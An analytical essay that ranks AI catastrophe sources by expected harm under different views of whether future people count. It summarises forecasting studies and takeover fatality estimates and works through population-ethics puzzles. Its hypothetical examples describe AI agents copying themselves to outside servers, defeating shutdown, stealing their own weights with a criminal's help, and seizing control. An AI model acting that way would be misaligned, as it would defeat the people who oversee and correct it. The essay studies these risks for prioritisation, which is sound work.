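# Ranking AI risks by harm to people now alive and by harm to the long-term future

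## What is being ranked and whose harm counts

Artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe in several ways. Terrorists might use an AI system to design a pathogen, AI systems might permanently escape human control, or a small group of people might use AI to seize a country and keep power. Governments, companies and charities have limited money and attention for these dangers, so researchers rank them, but their rankings differ. Researchers disagree partly about how likely each catastrophe is and what it would do. The rest of the disagreement is moral and concerns whose harm counts, in particular how much people in the distant future matter compared with people alive today.

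Two analysts who agree on every probability can still rank risks differently because they disagree about whose harm counts. In an invented example, Ana and Ben both see a 5% chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that kills 1 billion people and leaves the rest to rebuild, and a 0.5% chance of an AI takeover that kills all 8 billion. Ana counts only deaths among people now alive. The pandemic causes 50 million expected deaths and the takeover 40 million, so she ranks the pandemic first. Ben also counts the people who would have lived later if humanity had survived. The pandemic's survivors still have descendants, but the takeover leaves no one to have them. If Ben expects more than 2 billion of these later people, about fifteen years of births at today's rate, he ranks the takeover first.

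### The risk sources

A risk source is a kind of cause of AI catastrophe. By the late 2010s, analysts commonly divided these sources into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division was too narrow and that a structural perspective was also needed, to cover harms that arise even when nobody misuses a system and no system malfunctions. A ranking by harm also needs entries for takeover by AI systems and seizure of power by people, because their worst effects may come from who rules afterwards and for how long.

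*Misuse* means people using AI to cause mass harm. For example, a small group with little laboratory training might get an AI system to guide it through making a biological weapon. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that the system may work exactly as designed; the intent to harm comes from the humans.

In an *AI takeover*, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. For example, AI agents running a developer's data centres might copy themselves to servers elsewhere, defeat every attempt to shut them down, and end up directing factories and armies toward goals no human chose. A takeover doesn't have to involve deaths. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) reserves the term "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and notes that even the impossible cases need not end in extinction. People might live on in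 a dystopia, or at the margins of a world run by AI systems, with no way to regain control. How such a takeover compares with a pandemic that kills a billion people depends heavily on the moral view, and a definition that required mass death would rule out that comparison.

In a *power seizure*, a small group uses AI to take and hold control of a state or the world. For example, a head of government might replace soldiers and police, who could refuse an unlawful order, with AI systems that carry out any order. Some definitions of misuse do not cover every power seizure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for handling severe risks, defines misuse as a user instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's intent. That definition would exclude a developer that seized power with its own system.

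*Accidents* are unintended harms caused by a system's error. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not register that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and burns it out. That would cause a power cut. A catastrophe would require the same error in many grids at once, or an error in a system that controls weapons. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe used "accident" more broadly, for any harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, which would include most takeovers. Shah and colleagues divide those harms into mistakes, where the system did not know its outputs would cause harm, and misalignment, where it knowingly acted against the developer's intent. The results of misalignment range from mild, such as a confident answer that the system "knows" to be false, to extreme, such as takeover.

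*Structural change* covers harms that arise when AI changes incentives and institutions, with no single person or system at fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence. A country feels safe from a first strike if enough of its missiles and submarines would survive for it to strike back. If AI lets a rival track those weapons closely, the country may fear losing them, and in a crisis even a government with purely defensive aims comes under pressure to escalate first. The resulting war could be fought without any AI systems. They compare this with the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. On one contested reading, this helped cause the First World War.

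These sources of risk overlap. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the gradual accumulation of economic, cultural and governmental influence by AI systems as a route to loss of control, but it could also be classed as structural change. Even accidents can have structural causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that the Uber self-driving car in a fatal 2018 crash detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to have prevented the collision. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive car would compare badly with competitors' cars, at a time when the chief executive was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

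Overlap does little damage when choosing safeguards, since a developer can apply the safeguards for both causes. But if a ranking adds the same scenario's probability to both misuse and takeover, both look larger than they are. One workable rule is to classify each scenario by who or what was directing events when the harm became catastrophic. Takeover then includes the system that recruits a criminal, as well as the system that a terrorist steals but that escapes the terrorist's control and takes power for itself. If nobody was directing events, the scenario is an accident if one system's error explains it and structural change otherwise.

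### The score

With the sources separated, the calculation is short. Let $p_k(o)$ be the probability that source $k$ brings about outcome $o$ within some stated period, and let $b(o)$ be the badness of that outcome compared with how things would otherwise have gone. The source's score is

$$S_k = \sum_o p_k(o)\, b(o).$$

Scoring a source of risk means listing the separate outcomes it could produce, multiplying the badness of each by its probability, and adding up the results. Misuse might produce an outbreak that doctors contain, a pandemic that kills a billion people or, with much lower probability, human extinction. All of these count toward one score, and a very unlikely outcome can contribute most of it if it is bad enough.

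The probabilities describe the world, and Ana and Ben can share them. The moral view enters through $b$. In their simplified case each source has one outcome, and takeover outranks misuse when

$$\frac{b(\text{takeover})}{b(\text{pandemic})} > \frac{p(\text{pandemic})}{p(\text{takeover})}.$$

The right-hand side is 10, since the pandemic is ten times as likely as the takeover. Ana thinks the takeover is only eight times as bad, so she ranks misuse first. For Ben, the ratio of harms reaches 10 at 2 billion future lives and rises as he counts more. Evidence that the pandemic is likelier or the takeover less likely than he thought could still persuade him to rank misuse first, but it would have to raise the right-hand side above that ratio. If he expects a trillion future lives, even a certain pandemic would not be enough at the present odds of takeover. With the pandemic still at 5%, the takeover's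 probability would have to fall from 0.5% to below about 0.005%.

The EU's AI Act also defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, in *Article 3* as published by the European Commission. The definition gives no rule for combining the two and no scale of severity. The same article lists what makes an incident "serious": a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. A regulator can use this list because any one item is enough, but ranking risks requires someone to decide how many deaths are as bad as the permanent loss of political rights for a whole country.

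### Two ways of valuing outcomes

The *present-generation valuation* counts only what happens to people now alive. Their deaths count, and so do their injuries, their poverty and their loss of freedom, for as long as they live. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls this a person-affecting perspective and contrasts it with an impersonal one, which extends to all the generations that may or may not come to exist depending on what people do now. From the first, he observes, the risk that individuals die stands out; from the second, the risk to humanity's survival. (Philosophers use "person-affecting" for a wider family of views, some of which give future people a place.)

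One can use this valuation without believing that only present people matter. A critic on the forum LessWrong complained that Bostrom's calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply, in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, was that the stance's defender would not endorse it all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to work out what each part implies before combining them.

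A *longtermist valuation* gives most of the weight to effects on the far future. The name comes from longtermism, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes as the view that making the long-term future go better is one of today's main moral priorities. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, note that the recent defences of longtermism all appeal in some way to the astronomical scale of the far future. If civilisation could last for millions of years or spread to other stars, future people would vastly outnumber the living, so effects on them would dominate the total even if each person counted equally.

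In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object to a prominent longtermist argument because it implies that humanity should reduce the risk of existential catastrophe (extinction, or another permanent loss of most of what the future could hold) even if this requires extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They conclude that democratic governments cannot base their policy on this argument. They also argue that governments do not need it, since the case for preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters does not depend on longtermism. Ana can therefore be expected to take catastrophe seriously too. Her 50 million and 40 million expected deaths are both enormous, and she disagrees with Ben about which risk ranks higher.

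### People now alive and the harms AI already causes

Public argument often sets "present" harms against "future" ones, which makes it easy to confuse the question of who counts with the question of which events deserve attention. Someone who is concerned only for people now alive can still worry about more than the harms AI already causes, such as fraud or discrimination, because later harms could also affect people now alive.

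Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, and the average remaining life of a person alive today at about 40 years. At that daily rate, some 620 million people die in a decade, fewer than one in twelve of the 8 billion now living. With roughly 1.3 billion births added, about 85% of the people living ten years from now would be people who are already alive today. If a takeover happened then, a present-generation valuation would count the harm to all of them. In 2025, Shah and colleagues thought it plausible that developers would build powerful AI by 2030, which is well within that decade. Hardly anyone now alive would live to see a takeover in the 2130s, so Ana's score for it would fall almost to zero.

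In a well-known example of this confusion, a 2023 *Nature* editorial urged readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that we have no reason to care about only one of these, and that good regulation must address both. A more basic problem is that "tomorrow" may fall well within the lifetimes of the editorial's readers. Concern for people now alive therefore supports putting today's harms first only if the catastrophe is unlikely or far off.

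*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' reasoning about AI risk into chains of claims, found five speakers who thought other threats outweighed the existential risk from AI. They considered dangers such as climate change, nuclear war, man-made diseases and the use of AI in armed conflict close to certain, or at least easier to believe in. In two more chains, a distant timeline was the reason for putting immediate threats first. These are claims about probability and timing, so they belong in $p$, and evidence could change them.

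The label "neartermism" combines all of this. *Story Imprinting* (2026), a study of how AI assistants absorb traits from human characters, uses a rubric to sort an assistant's answers into longtermist and neartermist. The neartermist side includes the beliefs that people who are alive now or will be soon should count for much more than hypothetical people in the far future, that estimates of existential risk are uncalibrated guesses, that money should go to problems like global poverty and disease, and that expected-value reasoning breaks down at the scale of civilisations. This may work for classifying answers, but a person can hold any one of these beliefs and reject the others. The first changes $b$, the second casts doubt on $p$, and the last means rejecting the formula altogether. Someone who gives future people no weight and expects a takeover within ten years should rank takeover high,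 but doesn't fit naturally on either side of the rubric.

### Ranking risks and ranking work on them

A score measures how much harm to expect from a source, but where to work depends on how far extra effort would lower that score. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because they judge severe harm from them much less likely and because ordinary safety engineering already works well against them. They also leave out structural risks, which they call a much bigger category, because each tends to need its own remedy and because an AI developer can do little about problems that call for new norms or institutions. So their choice of topics is not a ranking by size. Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain why a single company has so little influence over structural risks. In many structural situations, the danger stays about the same if only one party changes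 its behaviour, so the parties have to act together. A treaty negotiator's time can therefore be well spent on a source of harm even if working on it would be a poor use of a laboratory's money.

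## Listing what each risk source could do

The list of outcomes used to score each source has to be detailed enough for people with different moral views to find what matters to them. Ana needs to know how many people would die, and Ben also needs to know whether anyone would survive to have children. To judge a dictatorship, both need to know who would rule and for how long.

### What the word "catastrophe" hides

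Surveys often use a single probability of "catastrophe" to cover both harm to people now alive and harm to the long-term future. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts rated the risks they knew about, read one another's anonymous reasons and revised their answers. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of severity. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale, such as authoritarian lock-in, in which a regime becomes fixed for a very long time. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts on average gave a 21% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% from the centralisation of power.

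The two figures are close, but they could reflect very different events. The first might come mostly from expensive cyberattacks that kill few people, and the second from regimes that last for centuries. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that lock-in may belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million on the severity scale, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. Ana and Ben would weigh deaths against lock-in differently, but the survey's scale had already fixed how the two compare, so neither can recover the separate probabilities they would need.

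Other researchers use "catastrophe" for much larger events. The Forecasting Research Institute counts an event as a catastrophe if more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people today, dies within five years. This definition puts a pandemic that kills just over 800 million people in the same class as extinction, and it excludes a takeover in which nobody dies.

A useful list records how many people die, what condition the survivors are in, and who holds power afterwards. Extinction needs its own entry even when another outcome kills almost as many people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of extinction pathways, explains why: people live far apart, in varied circumstances, and some could adapt to a severe disruption. Anyone arguing that a risk source could cause extinction therefore has to show why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Permanent loss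 of control also needs an entry, because it can happen gradually, without any disaster.

### The worked example

The table below replaces Ana and Ben's simpler case. All its probabilities and death tolls are invented. World population is 8 billion. The probabilities in every row cover the same period, which is short enough that nearly everyone affected is alive today.

| Source | Outcome | Probability | Deaths | Survivors | Control afterwards |
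|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Severe pandemic | 10% | 80 million | 7.92 billion | Existing governments |
| Biological misuse | Pandemic that kills 99% of people | 0.5% | 7.92 billion | 80 million | Whatever the survivors rebuild |
| Biological misuse | Extinction | 0.01% | 8 billion | None | Nobody |
| AI takeover | Everyone killed | 0.5% | 8 billion | None | AI systems |
| AI takeover | People alive without control | 1% | None | 8 billion | AI systems |
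| Power seizure | Lasting regime | 2% | 10 million | 7.99 billion | A small group of people |

The outcomes within each source are mutually exclusive, so the total chance of a takeover is 1.5%. To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out accidents and structural change and assumes that a takeover kills either everyone or no one.

The table has no column for how bad each outcome is, so Ana and Ben can accept every entry and still disagree about how, say, the second and third rows compare. The death tolls in those rows differ by only 1%, but one row leaves 80 million people, about as many as live in Germany, who might rebuild a civilisation.

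### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

Real probabilities for such a table would have to come largely from expert judgement, since none of the worst outcomes has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute collected separate forecasts for catastrophe and extinction in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. Its participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. They first made forecasts alone, then argued in teams, and could earn money for persuading others.

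Hadshar reports the tournament's forecasts for AI. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives those for genetically engineered pathogens, whether or not anyone used AI to make them. These are the medians for 2100:

| Cause | Forecasters | More than 10% of people die | Extinction | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
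| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Engineered pathogen | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Engineered pathogen | Biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |

Superforecasters thought AI was less than three times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but 38 times as likely to cause human extinction. Comparing the two sources on catastrophe alone would miss most of that difference. The experts' ratios were closer together, at four to one for catastrophe and three to one for extinction, with AI the more likely cause of both.

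The shares in the last column are rough because they divide one group median by another. The biorisk row is especially unreliable because only seven biorisk experts answered its survey. The organisers had kept the pathogen questions out of the main tournament, fearing that discussion would produce dangerous information, and used this survey instead. The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. The median biorisk expert expected no bioweapon attack by 2050 that killed at least 100,000 people. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates to particular routes, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on purpose.

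An analyst who uses these forecasts in a table like the worked example must first subtract the extinction risk from the catastrophe risk. The AI experts' 12% includes their 3% for extinction, which leaves about 9% for catastrophes with survivors. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave a 4% chance, and biorisk experts 10.25%, that engineered pathogens would kill more than 1% of people, or 80 million in a population of 8 billion. The biorisk experts' 10.25% is close to the figure in the first row of the worked example, but their 1% for extinction is a hundred times the figure in the third row.

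Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially changed the other's views after months of argument. In a later Forecasting Research Institute project, reported in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI discussed their disagreements. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

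The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cited a public survey in which estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that wording probably affected tournament participants less. Who took part may also have affected the tournament's results. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

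The 2022 forecasts for AI are also out of date. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. By their own reasoning, the forecasters should raise their estimates of AI risk when progress is faster. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that AI would be able to replace human labour by 2070, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. This does not show that the more worried experts were right about extinction, because accuracy on the 38 questions that the institute could check by 2025 had no significant correlation with views on long-term risk.

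Newer forecasts take the pace of progress into account. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with its standing panel in May and June 2026. The survey included a slow scenario, in which AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, and a fast one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then. In the slow scenario, the median expert's probability that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period was 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the fast scenario, it was 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

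These questions don't cover extinction or a takeover that kills few people. A separate question is closer to power seizure: if progress is fast, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. But that figure is not an estimate for the last row of the table, because an authoritarian government can come to power without AI and can fall a few years later.

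There is better evidence on how much AI changes the danger from misuse. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of several expert teams on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

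The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts synthesise influenza. That forecast fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and the law required DNA-synthesis companies to screen their customers and orders.

At 1.5% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is about 14%, compared with 3% at the lower rate. The 14% figure doesn't support the 10% in the first row of the worked example, because that row's 80 million deaths are 800 times the study's threshold. An analyst would still need to know how often an epidemic that kills 100,000 people goes on to kill tens of millions.

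### Would a takeover kill everyone?

Researchers who think an AI takeover is likely disagree about how many people would survive it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*).

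Their argument does not require the AI to hate people. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if powerful systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. An AI that cared a little might leave humanity a small share, but Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky makes the same point in the *Transcript* of a Bankless podcast interview. If they are right, a developer who had lost control of an AI could hardly count on it to care even slightly about people.

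In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, the expected death toll is about half of the people now alive, with a 25% chance of human extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative.

Greenblatt agrees that an AI with all the power and no reason to spare people would kill them, probably as a by-product of industry that boiled the oceans or took the planet apart. But he thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion into space by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a very weak motive might be enough. He puts the chance of such a motive at about 85%. It might come from the AI's training, or from others, such as aliens it meets later, who would offer it something in return for sparing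 humanity. He also sees a roughly 20% chance that a weak motive would fail, because the AI was impatient, was racing against other AI systems, or never got round to something that mattered so little to it.

Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 percentage points of his extinction estimate. He adds about 4 points for AI systems that actively want people dead, or want to do something equivalent to them, and about 5 for the takeover itself, since killing people could make it easier to seize or keep power. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, some of them in failed attempts along the way. The total is

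$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51.$$

The argument is weakest where it moves from an AI caring slightly about people to the AI giving up a small share of resources for them. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a commenter objected that a billionth of the reachable universe might still be an entire galaxy. A shopper who likes peaches far more than apples buys only peaches, rather than spending a small share of the budget on apples. In the same way, an AI that placed a little value on Earth and more on a galaxy would take the galaxy. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means being willing to give up that billionth. He said that people often have motives of this kind, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

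It is an open question whether training would produce the shopper's kind of preference or Greenblatt's, and his estimate depends heavily on the answer. Another commenter accepted the general argument but put the chance of even slight caring at no more than 10–15%. If Greenblatt used that number instead of 85%, most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares would disappear.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that an AI takeover would often kill about half of humanity. He argues that people who saw the oceans start to boil would fight, so either they would win early or the AI would try to exterminate them. He compares this to a pandemic in which the health system keeps deaths low until hospitals fail, and then deaths rise steeply. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that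 it kills everyone or leaves a few alive in zoo-like conditions.

Levin then says that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. That number follows only if every takeover kills more than 1% of people. A bloodless takeover, like the one in the fifth row of the worked example, would fall into his 63% and be left out of the calculation. His 89% and Greenblatt's 50% therefore differ partly because Levin and Greenblatt count different outcomes as takeovers.

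In the worked example, a takeover has a one in three chance of killing everyone. Greenblatt's figures would lower that to one in four and require another row, in which many people die and the rest lose control. Yudkowsky and Soares would move the whole 1.5% chance of takeover into the row where everyone dies. Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements on this point should change what anyone does, since even survivors would lose power and the future would probably be much worse. Ben may agree, but Ana has less reason to, because moving the whole 1.5% would triple the expected deaths from takeover.

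### Double counting and missing routes

It is easy to count the same risk twice when adding published forecasts. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Their experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 21% for the first category and 21.5% for the second. These add up to 42.5%, but if the experts had mostly the same attacks in mind, the chance of catastrophic harm from either category would be nearer 22%.

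The tournament's forecasts overlap in the same way. Hadshar lists bioweapons among the ways participants thought AI could cause a catastrophe, so an AI that released an engineered virus could count under both AI and pathogens. If the AI was acting for itself, and so directing events, the scenario belongs under takeover, and the analyst has to remove it from the pathogen forecast.

The opposite mistake is to assume that each source's effects end with the disaster it causes. Suppose that in one of every fifty severe pandemics, a government uses AI surveillance to enforce emergency rule and never gives up that power. The worked example has no row for 80 million deaths followed by a lasting regime. Adding one would take 0.2 percentage points from the first row, leaving 9.8%. The expected deaths would stay the same, so the change might matter little to Ana, but the new row could matter more to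 Ben than the first.

Work to reduce the risk from one source can also increase the risk from another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an AI that reliably pursued human goals would not disempower humanity, but that the people who controlled it would hold an unparalleled concentration of power. Suppose better alignment halved the 1.5% chance of an AI takeover, but a third of the prevented takeovers became seizures of power by people instead. The chance of such a seizure would rise from 2% to 2.25%. An analyst who left that estimate at 2% would overstate the benefit of the alignment work, by an amount that depends on how bad the new rulers would be.

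## Choosing a view about future people

How bad a lasting dictatorship would be depends partly on whether the people born under it count. Ana leaves them out, while Ben counts them along with everyone who would never exist because of extinction. Many people find a middle position more attractive. They would count the misery of future people under a dictatorship but wouldn't consider the absence of future people a loss.

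That position is a person-affecting view. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* defines such views as those on which the moral importance of a person's wellbeing depends on when that person exists, or on whether they would exist anyway. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, regardless of when people exist or whether they would exist anyway.

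### Making people happy and making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the person-affecting idea in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." A doctor who cures a sick child makes someone's life better. A couple who decide not to have a child don't make anyone's life worse, even if the child would have been happy, because there is nobody who missed out.

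Few people are equally neutral about creating miserable people. If a couple knew their child would live in constant pain, most of us would say they had a strong reason not to conceive. Philosophers call this combination of views the procreation asymmetry. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas, 2019) states it for a choice between creating no one and creating some extra people, with no effect on anyone else. We ought not to create the extra people if they would certainly have bad lives, and we may create them, but don't have to, if their lives would certainly be good. In a talk about the paper, Thomas gave the usual reason: a person with a miserable life is a victim with a complaint against whoever created them, but if a happy person is never created, no one exists to complain. By this reasoning, a regime that torments its subjects for centuries may have billions of victims,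 while extinction has none among the unborn.

John Broome showed that neutrality about adding happy people is hard to state without contradiction. Greaves's *Population axiology* gives a short version of his argument, in which a number represents a person's lifetime wellbeing and lives above zero are worth living. If adding a person always leaves the world exactly as good as before, then a world with Eve at level 5 is as good as a world without her, and so is a world with Eve at level 100. The two worlds with Eve are therefore equally good. But the second is clearly better, since the same people exist in both and Eve is far better off in the second.

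A defender of neutrality can reply that the worlds with and without Eve are incomparable rather than equally good. Broome answers that this makes neutrality "greedy", an objection that *On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) discusses. Suppose Adam is at 10 and Eve does not exist. According to neutrality, adding Eve at 5 makes things neither better nor worse. Lowering Adam to 9 and raising Eve to 8 is then an improvement, because the total rises from 15 to 17. If this last world were worse than the first, the world with Eve at 5 would also be worse than the first, which contradicts neutrality. So the last world is not worse than the first, even though Adam has lost something and Eve's existence was supposed to count for nothing. A ranking built on this kind of neutrality could fail to count a catastrophe as worse than its absence, because nearly every catastrophe changes who lives afterwards.

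### Whose wellbeing counts

Another approach is to specify which people count and add up only their wellbeing. Greaves describes three versions, which treat the outcomes in the worked example differently.

*Presentism* counts only people alive now, as Ana does. On this view, extinction is only about 1% worse than the 99% die-off, and it makes no difference whether the lasting regime falls in a century or survives for ten thousand years. Greaves objects that presentism ignores too much. It implies that two futures with equally many people, none of them yet born, are equally good even if everyone is blissful in one and lives in hell in the other.

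*Necessitarianism* counts only people who will exist whatever we do. For catastrophes, this is nearly the same as presentism, because someone who would be born in 2080 if humanity survived won't exist if it dies out, and the survivors of a die-off would have different children than they otherwise would have. Greaves points out that the view also makes rankings depend on which options are available. If the options are extinction, a free society and a dictatorship, no unborn person exists in all three, so necessitarianism ignores the unborn even when comparing the free society with the dictatorship.

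*Actualism* counts everyone who will in fact exist, so its ranking of outcomes depends on which future happens. If humanity survives, future people are actual and their good lives count in favour of having survived, but if it dies out, they never exist and their absence doesn't count. This is a problem for an analyst, who needs a ranking before knowing which future will happen. The same problem arises with a dictatorship in which life is mediocre but worth living. Once it exists, its subjects are actual, and they would not have existed in the free society that could have taken its place. On the version of actualism Greaves considers, the dictatorship then counts as the better outcome.

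A defender of any of these views can amend it to count the bad lives of people it would otherwise leave out. Thornley calls the amended views asymmetric and the originals symmetric. An asymmetric presentist still ignores the descendants who would never be born because of extinction, but counts every miserable life under a dictatorship, however far in the future.

### An AI policy that changes who is born

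Even someone who wants to count all future people has trouble explaining how a policy could harm them. This is Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes one of his cases, in which a community uses up its natural resources. People live slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that, though their lives are still worth living.

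An AI policy could have the same structure. Suppose a government can hand policing, the courts and broadcasting to AI systems at once, or phase the systems in slowly with safeguards. People live slightly better for a century under the fast policy. Then a small group gains control of the systems, and average wellbeing is 30, compared with 80 under the slow policy. The population is the same size under both policies.

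The two policies also lead people to take different jobs, move to different cities and meet different partners. Even couples who would have met under either policy conceive at different moments, from a different egg and sperm, and so have different children. After about a century, almost nobody living under the fast policy would have existed under the slow one. The people at level 30 therefore can't complain that they would have been at 80 under the slow policy, because other people would have existed instead. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, the fast policy has made nothing worse, and it benefited the people who lived in the first century.

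David Boonin accepts this conclusion. He thinks it seems wrong only because a low quality of life usually means that somebody has become worse off, and we have trouble keeping separate the unusual case in which nobody has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people who have had the distinction clearly in mind since Parfit still think using up the resources was wrong.

Other philosophers argue that a choice can wrong people without making them worse off. James Woodward uses the example of an airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of Smith's race. The refusal violates Smith's rights even if the plane later crashes and kills everyone aboard. Similarly, the regime's subjects might have a right not to live under rulers who answer to nobody. Parfit doubted that such rights could explain the wrong, since people who are glad to exist may not regret the choice and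 would, in effect, waive the right.

Melinda Roberts, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, thinks the problem rests on a mistake about probability. Before the government decides, any particular future person has a tiny chance of existing under the fast policy, and about the same chance under the slow one. If that chance is one in a trillion either way, the person's expected wellbeing is 30 trillionths with the fast policy and 80 trillionths with the slow one, so the fast policy is worse for them after all. This reasoning seems to threaten neutrality, because extinction would reduce the same person's chance of existing, and so their expected wellbeing, to zero. Roberts avoids that result by holding that a loss matters morally only in a future where the person who bears it exists.

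A fourth reply matches people across futures. On what Thornley calls *narrow* views, a person in one future corresponds only to the same person in another. *Wide* views first match anyone who exists in both futures with themselves, then pair off as many of the rest as possible, so someone at 30 under the fast policy corresponds to someone at 80 under the slow one. The shortfall of 50 then counts as if one person had suffered it. Wide views give the answer most people want, but they weaken the original idea, because the slow policy counts as better without being better for any particular person.

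The choice between a narrow and a wide view determines whether most of the harm from a lasting regime counts. If the regime's subjects have lives worth living, then on a narrow view it harms mainly the people already alive when it takes power. A wide view also counts the shortfall in welfare of every later generation for as long as the regime lasts.

### The repugnant conclusion

The total view avoids the non-identity problem. If 10 billion people live at wellbeing level 80 instead of 30, the total is 500 billion higher, whether or not they are the same people. But the total also rises when more people exist. Ten billion people at level 100 have a total wellbeing of 1 trillion, while 2 trillion people at level 1, with lives barely worth living, have a total of 2 trillion. The total view therefore ranks the second world higher. More generally, for any population, however happy, it ranks some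 much larger population with lives barely worth living as better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

The total view can also demand a great deal from people now alive. Thornley imagines a good future with $10^{17}$ wonderful lives, and asks when the present generation should make its own lives barely worth living to raise the chance of that future. Eight billion lives divided by $10^{17}$ is 0.00000008, so on the total view a gain of about eight in a hundred million would be enough. (Thornley's own figure is ten times as high, apparently by a slip.)

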